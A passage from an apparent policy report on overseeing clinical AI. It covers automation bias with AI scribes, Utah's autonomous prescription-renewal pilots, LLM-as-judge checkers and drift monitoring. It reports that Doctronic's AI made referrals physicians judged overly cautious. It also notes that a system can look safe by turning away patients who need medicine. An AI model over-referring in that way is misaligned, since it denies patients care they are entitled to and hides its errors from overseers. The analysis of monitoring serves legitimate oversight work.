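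Concentrating review on complicated notes seems worthwhile if staff can identify them. The blog rationals describes a 2026 survey in which nearly a third of GPs using scribes said that mistakes occurred often or always, and one in seven reported errors with significant or critical consequences. Problems clustered in complex histories, consultations with several people and those not in English. The account is second-hand, and e can't be estimated from GPs' impressions, but the pattern is plausible and a practice could start by focusing its review on these consultations.

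By the same formula, a more accurate tool can leave more errors uncaught. If an update halves the scribe's error rate to 1 per cent, but doctors come to trust it and catch only 50 per cent of its errors instead of 80, the number of uncaught errors rises from 40 to 50. Nobody knows how often this happens, but Dratsch and colleagues built up their radiologists' trust with only ten correct suggestions.

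### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Organisations usually try training first. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong AI advice still misled doctors who had taken 20 hours of it. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training helped, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may gain more from a language model when they have had AI-literacy training, but gaining more from good advice is a different skill from rejecting bad advice. A hospital that trains its staff should test them afterwards on cases where the AI is wrong.

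Explanations of AI output work less well than their popularity suggests. Many are approximations computed after the prediction, and they don't reproduce how the model reached it. Sánchez adds that different methods can produce contradictory explanations for the same output. A persuasive explanation may therefore increase trust in both right and wrong answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of this benefit, and adding the model's step-by-step reasoning didn't restore it.

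Agreement between the doctor and the AI is risky too. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite research by Rosenbacke and others on "false confirmation", in which the AI agrees with a doctor's wrong first assessment and the doctor looks no further. This affects an estimated 5 to 30 per cent of decisions, depending on how accurate the doctor and the system are, and explanations don't meaningfully reduce it. Most policies instruct clinicians to take care when they disagree with the software, but rarely cover cases where both are wrong in the same way, which the clinician has no way of detecting.

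Explanations that point to something checkable are more promising. If a scribe links "stopped taking warfarin" to the moment in the recording when the patient said it, the doctor can listen to five seconds of audio and compare the note with the evidence, instead of judging how reasonable the note sounds.

One randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, directly supports showing uncertainty. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Unlike in the earlier trial, one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

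This is encouraging, but it comes from a preprint with written cases, and the true effect could be small. The rating was an average from three language models of different families, so the doctors were in effect getting more machine opinions. The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light produced the effect. In practice, if all three models make the same mistake, the doctor sees a green light next to a wrong diagnosis and may check it less carefully than she would with no light.

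The case for second readers is strongest in breast screening, where European guidelines recommend double reading. The value of a second reader depends on independence. If two radiologists see the same misleading prompt, they may both follow it, and the 50 errors in the third row of the table would be too low. One solution is to hide the AI's result from the radiologists, as in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if the AI's score was above a set threshold, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. This triple reading did better than conventional reading.

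The arrangement protects the radiologists' first judgment from automation bias, though the consensus meeting could still be swayed. It doesn't reduce the number of readings, however, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries already find double reading hard to sustain because they lack breast radiologists. MASAI was attractive because it did reduce readings. A doctor using a chatbot for diagnosis could take a simpler approach and write down her own list of possible diagnoses before she opens it. Sánchez recommends forming hypotheses first, but the proposal still needs a trial.

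Protected time has the least direct evidence because none of the trials above gave one group of doctors more time than another. Gaube and colleagues do, however, count the time available for review among the organisational conditions for effective oversight. A doctor who signs 30 scribe notes a day needs half an hour to spend a minute on each. If her practice bought the scribe to fit in more appointments, she probably doesn't have that half hour.

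A practice could test how much a longer review helps doctors catch errors. Rereading real notes would be slow, because at an error rate of 2 per cent, 500 notes would contain only about ten errors. It would be quicker to plant 50 known errors in a set of test notes, give doctors 20 seconds for some notes and a minute for others, and count how many errors they catch in each case.

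## Systems that act without a person reviewing each case

Some AI systems now act without a person reviewing each case, unlike AI scribes, whose notes a doctor at least sees, even with only 20 seconds to check them. People therefore have to exercise control before and after the system acts. Beforehand, they decide which cases it may handle and when it must hand one over to a person. Afterwards, they check a sample of its decisions, and someone must have the power to suspend the system and be accountable for its mistakes. This is at most "human on the loop" oversight, in which a person supervises the system but does not approve each decision.

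### Diabetic eye screening

The best-known early example is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018 to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. It analyses retinal photographs in an ordinary clinic and gives a result without a specialist interpreting them. The result is a referral to an eye specialist, a recommendation to screen again in 12 months, or a notice that the images are too poor to use. In a trial of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, it detected about 87 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others.

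The original authorisation covered only adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss were supposed to see a specialist instead. A specialist examines everyone the system refers and can correct its false alarms. But no specialist examines the patients it clears, who include 13 of every 100 people with the disease.

The product is now called LumineticsCore, and the FDA has since cleared competitors, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS. Autonomous screening products are therefore an established type of medical device, but they don't treat patients.

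### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further by letting AI issue prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company and the relevant regulator to set aside particular state rules for a limited time. In October 2025, it signed such an agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company, and the pilot became public in January 2026. The signed text is still titled Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It sets out the following process:

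1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If the dose or schedule has changed, a Utah-licensed clinician takes over.
3. The system asks about her condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests.
4. If her answers fit its clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must hand the case to a physician if it is complex, the information conflicts or there is a safety concern.

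The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist sees that a renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a physician.

The system can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. But the original list of 191 drugs ranged from vitamin D to apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, which is used for headaches, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

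Physicians review fewer cases as the pilot advances. In the first phase, they approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, they review every renewal afterwards, and in the third, only a sample. Utah has used similar phases for other companies. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes the terms for Legion Health, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes those for Nolla Health, whose system can start a new treatment.

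| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew common prescriptions | Renew some psychiatric prescriptions | Prescribe creams and gels for acne |
| Review before issue | First 250 patients; later changed to 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 cases | Next 400 patients |
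| Later sampling | 5–10% a month | Sampling, plus audits after incidents | At least 10% a month |
| Physician agreement needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then 99% | At least 95%, and no missed "hard stops", such as pregnancy |

Counting by medication group is a clear improvement, because 250 prescriptions spread evenly over 191 drugs would have given physicians one or two examples of each.

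### The first five months

The published results come from the first phase, in which a physician approved every renewal. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In most of the cases where the physician did not agree, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28 per cent of cases to a physician, who considered 31 per cent of these referrals overly cautious.

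Doctronic sent the disputed renewals to a second physician. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. This figure favours the AI because Doctronic sought second opinions only on renewals the first physician had questioned, so they could reverse an objection but not an approval. If Utah measured agreement the same way for both companies, Doctronic would have failed Legion's 98 per cent test on either figure.

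The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information its AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a patient's recent fall, the reviewer might miss it too and approve a blood thinner. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's slides for its medical board list better record access and outside validation of the data among the planned or completed improvements. The slides also report that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, which is a fairer standard than perfect agreement.

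About three months into the pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases. Outside security testing found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, though the state thinks the pilot's limits make harm to typical users unlikely.

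The lack of reported incidents is only mildly reassuring. Doctronic must report harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who bleeds after a renewal may go to an emergency department where staff have never heard of Doctronic, so the company may not learn of the harm.

### How much a sample can reveal

If physicians review 250 renewals and find no dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors could still plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent, or 120 in 10,000. After 1,250 reviews without a dangerous error, the upper limit falls to about 0.24 per cent. These limits hold only if the reviewers would recognise every dangerous error and later patients resemble the first ones.

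Sampling is slow to catch rare errors. If the system issues 2,000 renewals a month and two are dangerous, a random 10 per cent sample has a 19 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a 5 per cent sample has about a 10 per cent chance. Over a year, the chances rise to 92 and 71 per cent, so reviewers would probably find a persistent fault eventually, but by then most of the affected patients would have taken the drug.

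With a purely random sample, reviewers also spend as much effort on a vitamin D renewal as on one for apixaban. They could instead check every renewal of the riskiest drugs and sample the rest, partly at random, so they can still estimate the overall error rate. They should also sample refusals and referrals, because a system can look safe by turning away patients who need their medicine. Doctronic's agreement provides for a quarterly analysis of referred cases.

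Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can correct the system's overly cautious referrals by tuning it to approve more renewals. That may help patients, but it changes the system physicians have been testing. The state should require a new period of full review after any substantial change to the hand-over rules.

### Who can stop the pilot and who answers for errors

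The state or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. It also ends if the company breaches its obligations and can't produce an adequate plan to fix the problem. The initial term ran for 12 months, to October 2026. In late October, the state's public FAQ still described any continuation as a decision the state had to make.

Under the agreement, no error rate or type of injury automatically suspends the system. Utah's rules for newer pilots in which AI starts treatment are better. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the event triggers an immediate pause and a return to physician review of every case. Because the pause is automatic, officials don't have to decide whether one injury is serious enough to justify it while the company argues that it isn't.

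Each prescription carries a licensed physician's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presents this as accountability and says that licensing standards for the professionals involved are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement. In it, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient.

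Injured patients can still sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, considers the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. In the third phase, most prescriptions will carry the name of someone who hasn't read them. It would be more useful to name the person who sets the hand-over rules and can turn off renewals for a drug.

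### The federal heart failure programme

The US government wants to build a system that does much more. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding a four-year, $62.7 million programme called ADVOCATE. Three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, will each develop an AI agent that supports heart failure patients between visits. The agents' tasks include writing and modifying prescriptions, according to the ARPA-H launch notice. According to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, the agents are meant to do only clinical work that a cardiologist could do over the phone.

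Changing a dose is harder than renewing one. A patient who gains two kilograms in three days may be retaining fluid and need more of her diuretic, but too much could dehydrate her and damage her kidneys. The agent has to decide whether to change the dose itself or call the clinical team, and a delay can be as harmful as a wrong dose.

Updoc plans to have a language model talk to the patient, while rules written by clinicians will check every proposed action against approved protocols before the system carries it out. This division is sensible because engineers can test a rule such as "never exceed this dose" far more thoroughly than a free conversation. The rules still depend on accurate information, so they won't help if, for example, the patient's scale is broken.

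The developers must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of receiving their contracts. Duke University will lead tests across five health systems and rural sites. Kaiser Permanente plans to run the agents in the background before conducting randomised trials, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the programme independently. This is a stronger plan for gathering evidence than Utah's. ARPA-H has not yet announced results, and its estimate of $28 billion in annual savings depends on the programme succeeding.

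### Automated checkers

Nobody can read every conversation if thousands of patients use these systems each day. Doctronic's agreement therefore provides for a second language model, an "LLM as a judge", to review all patient interactions. For ADVOCATE's larger version, Stanford University will build a supervisory agent that filters out unusual cases, applies fixed rules and then sends some cases to an auditing model, which gives a reason for its verdict on each claim.

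There is little evidence yet that such checkers make care safer. Utah's published results compare Doctronic's AI with physicians, not with its automated judge, and Stanford's system is still a plan. The closest evidence comes from the earlier trial of traffic-light ratings for ChatGPT's advice, in which doctors still made the decisions.

A checker can fail on the same cases as the system it checks. Suppose a prescribing system makes 20 dangerous errors in 10,000 renewals, and a checker catches 80 per cent of the errors it has enough information to detect. If it has enough information to detect all 20, four remain. If half arose because patients never mentioned a new medicine, the checker catches eight of the other ten and 12 remain. If the checker is a second model from the same developer, it may also have the same incorrect information about a drug as the first.

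If the checker also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the safe renewals, it raises about 200 false alarms alongside its eight correct ones. A physician who sees 25 false alarms for every correct one may soon start dismissing alarms. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce her workload but let more errors through, and a person has to be accountable for that choice.

People also have to check renewals that the checker passed, since its alerts can't show how many errors it misses. They could also plant known errors to test it, as a practice could with scribe notes. Baydili and colleagues recommend limits on what such AI agents may do, records that people can audit, ways to recover from errors, and escalation to a person. An automated checker can support all of these, but it needs the same controls.

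### Care from AI or no care at all

Supporters of these systems argue that many patients would realistically get no care otherwise. Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician, writes in the Los Angeles Times that he sees patients who have run out of essential medicines and can't get refills. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy estimates in material on Legion's pilot that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. ARPA-H points out that nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist.

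Doctronic says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction. If that is the usual alternative, an AI system that asks every patient about side effects could be safer. Oskowitz goes much further, calling it "infinitely safer than a human doctor" in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Nothing published supports this. The company's main study found that its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases, which is a different task from renewing long-term medicines.

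Critics think renewing a prescription takes more judgment than supporters admit. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes for a renewal may mention a headache or rash, and a clinician has to decide whether the drug caused it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

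The state refused the next day, answering in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it did little to address concerns about later phases, when that review would end. The state later formed a working group with the board, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews in Nolla's acne pilot.

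Everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Zikry works for Counsel Health, a company that uses AI to provide care, and Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. Utah's commerce department denies any financial interest in the outcome, but its director has said the pilot is also meant to encourage entrepreneurs. The American Medical Association represents physicians, whose work these systems could replace, and objects to AI practising without them. Mello and Aaron's stakes are less obvious. None of this shows whether the systems are safe.

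The critics are right that much existing guidance doesn't fit these systems. The FDA's exemption for decision support assumes that a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, and WHO wants clinicians to be able to override AI. Neither protects a patient who has already taken a month's pills by the time her renewal is sampled for review. Zikry likewise argues that the most autonomous clinical AI is in practice the least regulated, and wants independent evidence of safety before release. Utah can waive only its own rules, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

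The "no care" argument is strongest for patients who have no other way to get treatment, and Utah hasn't shown how many of Doctronic's users are in that position. They all already have a prescription, so a clinician has treated each of them at some point. The state could ask users what they would have done without Doctronic, then compare their missed doses, hospital visits and side effects with those of similar patients who renewed through a clinic. A system that makes occasional mistakes may still benefit a rural patient who would have gone without her blood pressure tablets, but it would benefit a patient much less if her doctor would have renewed the prescription the same afternoon.

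## Monitoring, updating and withdrawal

Sampling like the kind Utah plans for its prescription pilot has to continue for as long as a system is in use, because the system's accuracy can change after it passes its tests, even if nobody changes the software. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patients, data inputs and health care infrastructure among the causes of this performance drift. It adds that evaluation of many AI devices still relies mainly on past records or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict performance as conditions change.

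### What changes after deployment

Any of these changes could affect the stroke tool. If a neighbouring hospital closes its emergency department, the tool may start to receive scans from older patients, whose brains more often show damage from earlier strokes. If ambulances get faster, doctors will scan patients sooner after a stroke, when the signs on a CT are fainter. A new scanner may produce images unlike those in the training data. The developer may also release an update that detects more strokes overall but misses more small bleeds.

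Staff behaviour changes too. The UK's medical device regulator tests AI devices with manufacturers and NHS teams in a programme called the AI Airlock. According to BioSpace's *The Regulation Of New Medical Tech Is Becoming A Lifelong Process*, the programme's June 2026 report found that users tend to scrutinise a system less as it proves reliable. The article is a company press release, but the finding fits the experiments on automation bias. A radiologist using the stroke tool could therefore miss more strokes over time, even if the tool performs as well as it did on the first day.

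Drift also affects standard risk formulas. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a UK study of 227,087 adults who had heart surgery. The study compared machine-learning models with EuroSCORE II, a standard formula for predicting death after an operation. The machine-learning models' calibration drifted less but was not significantly better overall.

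Calibration can worsen while other measures of performance hold steady. Suppose surgery becomes safer and deaths fall from 4 to 3 in every 100 operations. A score that still predicts an average risk of 4 per cent now overstates the risk by a third, but it may rank patients as well as before. A hospital that tracks only the AUROC, which measures ranking, wouldn't notice, and its surgeons might turn away patients who would have done well.

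Generative AI has more parts that can change. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the underlying model, the prompts, the guardrails and the user interface. If the supplier of an ambient scribe rewrites its prompt to produce shorter notes, the product changes even though the model is the same, and the notes might leave out more allergies.

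### What to track and who has the data

| Measure | What it can reveal | Who usually has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the tool misses more strokes or raises more false alarms | Developer or hospital has the alerts; hospital has the final diagnoses, unless the patient went elsewhere |
| Calibration | Whether "70 per cent" still means 70 per cent | Developer or hospital has the scores; hospital has the outcomes |
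| Subgroup results | Whether accuracy has fallen for one group of patients | Hospital, if it records age, sex and ethnicity reliably |
| Override rate | How often staff reject the output | Whoever keeps the tool's log, often the developer |
| Incidents | Errors that staff or patients noticed | Hospital, developer and, for devices, the regulator |
| Software version | Whether a problem began with an update | Developer |

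Neither the developer nor the hospital can do all of this alone. The developer may know that the tool flagged 14 per cent of scans last month, but not which patients had a stroke. The hospital can look up the diagnoses, but may need the developer's log to match them with alerts and software versions, so it should secure access to that log in the contract.

Override rates are hard to interpret. If radiologists rejected 10 per cent of alerts in January and 3 per cent in June, the tool may have improved or the radiologists may have stopped checking the alerts. The hospital could find out by asking another radiologist to reread the scans from a sample of accepted alerts without seeing the tool's results.

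Counting alerts doesn't require any diagnoses and is worth doing because it can reveal a sudden failure, but it can't replace following up patients. Suppose 5 of every 100 scanned patients have had a stroke, and the tool flags 90 per cent of the strokes and 10 per cent of the other scans. It will flag 14 scans in 100. If it starts to find only 80 per cent of the strokes, it will flag 13.5, and nobody will notice the difference. A sudden drop to two alerts per 100 scans, however, would show that something had broken.

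### How long it takes to detect a fall in accuracy

Suppose the stroke tool had a sensitivity of 90 per cent when the hospital tested it, and the hospital wants to know whether this has fallen to 80 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The number of stroke patients it needs is approximately:

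n = [1.645√(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842√(0.8 × 0.2)]² / 0.1² ≈ 69

The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The 0.1 in the denominator is the fall in sensitivity the hospital wants to detect. Out of 69 strokes, the tool would miss about 7 at its old sensitivity and 14 at the lower one. The hospital should investigate if the tool has missed about 11 or more.

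If 5 per cent of scanned patients have had a stroke, the hospital needs to scan about 1,380 patients to include 69 with strokes, which takes 14 months at 100 patients a month. By then, the tool will have missed about seven strokes that it would once have found, and the hospital still has a one in five chance of not detecting the problem.

The hospital must also know the true diagnosis of all 1,380 patients, because any strokes the tool missed are among the patients it cleared. If staff follow up only the flagged patients, the tool will seem to have missed nothing. A patient who goes home after a clear result and has her stroke diagnosed at another hospital will count as correctly cleared unless the two hospitals share records.

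The time needed depends on the size of the hospital and the size of the fall. The formula is rough for the largest fall because that calculation involves few strokes.

| Patients scanned a month | From 90% to 60% (10 strokes) | From 90% to 80% (69 strokes) | From 90% to 85% (253 strokes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 months | 55 months | 17 years |
| 100 | 2 months | 14 months | 51 months |
| 500 | Under 1 month | 3 months | 10 months |
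| 2,000 | Under 1 month | Under 1 month | 3 months |

A small hospital that scans 25 patients a month would need more than four and a half years to detect the fall to 80 per cent, and the scanner or the software will probably have changed by then. Even the hospital that scans 100 a month would need more than 11 years to detect the same fall in a group that makes up a tenth of its patients. Testing the figures every month instead of once would catch a large fall sooner, but would also produce more false alarms unless the hospital set a stricter limit.

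Small hospitals therefore can't rely on their own statistics. Twenty hospitals that each scan 100 patients a month could together detect the fall in sensitivity from 90 to 80 per cent in about three weeks, provided it affected all of them, as a bad update might. Pooling helps much less with a local fault. If one hospital's new scanner cuts the tool's sensitivity there to 80 per cent, the average across the 20 falls only to 89.5 per cent.

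Each hospital can guard against local faults by checking the tool whenever something changes. After a software update, it can run the new version on a stored set of its own scans with known diagnoses, which takes hours instead of months. Stored scans don't help when the scanner is new, so a radiologist should read every scan promptly for the first few weeks, whatever the tool shows.

### Updates that need no new review

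In the United States, a developer must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. An exception applies to changes covered by a predetermined change control plan. The developer describes its intended changes in the plan, the FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the developer can then make those changes without a new application. FDA staff explained in a webinar that this exception is in the statute and covers all types of device.

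The agency's advice on writing these plans for AI is final. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) came out in December 2024, and the FDA reissued it in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise the reissued version, which keeps the rule that changes covered by a plan need no new application. According to the December 2024 text, a plan should have three parts:

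1. The description of modifications lists each change, the reason for it and the performance the developer expects afterwards.
2. The modification protocol explains how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with the pass mark fixed in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the developer will reduce the risks.

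The developer of the stroke tool might plan to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within 2 percentage points of the original version's. If a new version fails the test because of the change itself, the plan should require the developer to record the failure and not release the update.

The FDA wants developers to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one. The comparison with the original can catch small losses that add up over several updates. If each update were allowed to lose 2 percentage points against the previous version, five updates could take a tool from 90 to 80 per cent without failing that comparison.

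Planned changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the developer can test. The agency gives examples of changes that are and are not acceptable.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within the agreed margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
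| Skin lesion analysis for primary care | Use with two more smartphones whose cameras meet the specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Recommended ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients named in the plan | The same kind of retraining, but tested against a different reference standard |
| Check of feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |

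In the ventilator example, the developer makes a planned change but can't follow the agreed method, so it needs a new application. The guidance is non-binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A device that departs from its plan would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could take legal action such as seizing it or seeking an injunction.

The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself and for versions that differ between hospitals. With automatic updates, nobody approves each change, so people control the software mainly by writing and reviewing the plan. The agency suggests limiting what such software may change. Local versions could suit each hospital's patients better, but they would make pooled monitoring much harder because 20 hospitals might run 20 different models.

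Hospitals have a smaller part in this than developers or the FDA. The FDA recommends that developers use the labelling to tell users that a device has a plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. It also recommends that they describe the changes they have made and how the device now performs. But a hospital may have chosen its own alert threshold, as users of Epic's sepsis model must. If an update shifts the scores, the old threshold could produce many more alerts or far fewer. A hospital that wants time to test an update before it takes effect should put this in the contract.

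None of this applies to software outside device regulation. The supplier of an ambient scribe that only drafts notes can replace the underlying model overnight, and device law doesn't require it to test the new one or tell the doctors who use it.

### What the FDA has not settled

The FDA has said much less about how to monitor a device that nobody has changed. Its draft guidance on the whole device life cycle is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025). According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the draft includes recommendations on how and when companies should describe their monitoring plans in applications to sell a device.

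The draft is marked "Not for implementation", and even a final version would only be guidance. It was still a draft in July 2026. The FDA had put the final version on its B-list for the fiscal year ending 30 September 2026. Documents on that list come out "as resources permit", according to FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*.

The 2025 request for comment was an earlier step towards a policy on monitoring. The FDA asked companies, hospitals and others which measures they use, where they get the data, how they balance expert review against automated monitoring, and what prompts them to look more closely. It was particularly interested in methods already used on a large scale. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The agency stressed that the request was neither draft nor final guidance and proposed no policy change.

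On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. For this monitoring, companies might periodically repeat benchmark tests, have clinicians review samples of the output and watch for declining performance. The discussion paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

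Accepting weaker evidence at the start in exchange for later monitoring could get useful devices to patients sooner, and some faults only appear in real use. But the exchange is worthwhile only if the monitoring detects problems quickly. A manufacturer whose stroke-detection tool is used in hundreds of hospitals could detect a general fall in accuracy within weeks if those hospitals sent it their patients' final diagnoses. Without the diagnoses, it would not know how many strokes the tool had missed, however much other data it collected. The FDA should therefore decide who must supply patient outcomes before it accepts weaker evidence.

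### Why reporting systems miss AI errors

Regulators also rely on reports of harm. US rules require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals must report device-related deaths and serious injuries. These rules suit an infusion pump that stops or a hip implant that breaks, because staff can see that something is wrong and keep the broken part for inspection.

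When the stroke tool misses a stroke, it shows no error and leaves the scan unflagged, like most others. If a radiologist also misses the stroke, the hospital may record a human error and never mention the tool. If the patient deteriorates at home, the doctors who treat her next may not know that AI was involved.

It is also unclear whether a single miss is a malfunction. A tool with a sensitivity of 90 per cent should miss 10 strokes in 100, so any one miss is consistent with the tool working as advertised. A fault is visible only in the miss rate, such as when the tool starts to miss 20 strokes in 100. A system that collects reports of individual injuries isn't designed to detect this change, because it receives an unknown share of the errors and no count of the scans the tool got right.

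Reports that do arrive may not contain enough information to investigate. An engineer can examine a broken pump months later, but the developer may have updated the stroke tool since the error. A useful report would include the final diagnosis and the tool's log entry for the scan. The developer should also have to report a confirmed fall in accuracy, even if nobody can connect it to a particular injury.

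The number of recalls is a poor guide to safety. In the United States, a recall can be a correction, such as a software patch, or a removal from the market. A company that monitors its product closely may find more faults and issue more recalls than one that doesn't. A product with no recalls may be safe, or nobody may have measured how it performs.

Errors by software that isn't a device may never enter these systems. The confidential reporting that the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend would cover such software in US hospitals, but it is voluntary and depends on someone noticing the error.

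### Switching a system off

The hospital can suspend or retire the stroke tool, the developer can withdraw it, and the FDA can take legal action to stop its sale. The hospital can act fastest, but only if someone has the authority to suspend the tool at night and on weekends. If only a committee that meets monthly can do this, a faulty update could affect patients for weeks.

Hospitals can also lose a system they did not choose to withdraw. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) advises investors to check whether the supplier of a medtech company's underlying model can discontinue it and whether the company has a fallback. Hospitals should ask the same questions, because a practice could lose its ambient scribe if a supplier it has never dealt with discontinues the underlying model.

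Whether a hospital suspends an AI tool should depend on what would replace it as well as on how far its accuracy has fallen. A stroke tool that finds 80 per cent of strokes instead of 90 may still help a hospital where scans wait an hour for a radiologist. A hospital where radiologists read every scan within ten minutes would lose little by turning it off. Hospitals should make this comparison before anything goes wrong and write down what result would lead them to suspend the tool.

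Going back to the old way of working gets harder the longer a system has been in use. A breast-screening programme that adopted the Swedish trial's division of work and then had to switch off the software would need 79 per cent more readings. If it had let radiologists leave in the meantime, it would have to delay screening or drop the second reader. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests, but doesn't prove, that staff may also perform worse without the software than they did before it arrived.

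The hospital must also decide what to do about patients the tool has already assessed. Suppose it discovers that an update has been causing missed strokes for six months. At 100 scans a month, about 516 of the 600 scans will have gone unflagged. If a radiologist needs three minutes per scan, rereading them will take about 26 hours, and someone must then contact the patients whose strokes both the tool and staff missed. One hospital can manage this, but only if it kept the scans and knows when the update arrived.

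Guidance offers little help with withdrawing an AI system that fails. WHO asks institutions to have a process for dealing with such systems, and IMDRF wants developers to keep earlier versions available. In its request for comment, the FDA asked how organisations respond when performance declines, but not who may switch a device off or what should replace it.

Change control plans leave a related gap. If a developer retrains a drifting model and the new version fails its test, the developer shouldn't release it, but the old, drifting version remains in use. The plan should also state when the developer will tell hospitals to stop using the old version.

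A hospital could test its arrangements by switching off the stroke tool for one announced shift, with extra staff on hand, and recording how long each urgent scan waits for a radiologist.

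## Oversight in public health and health policy

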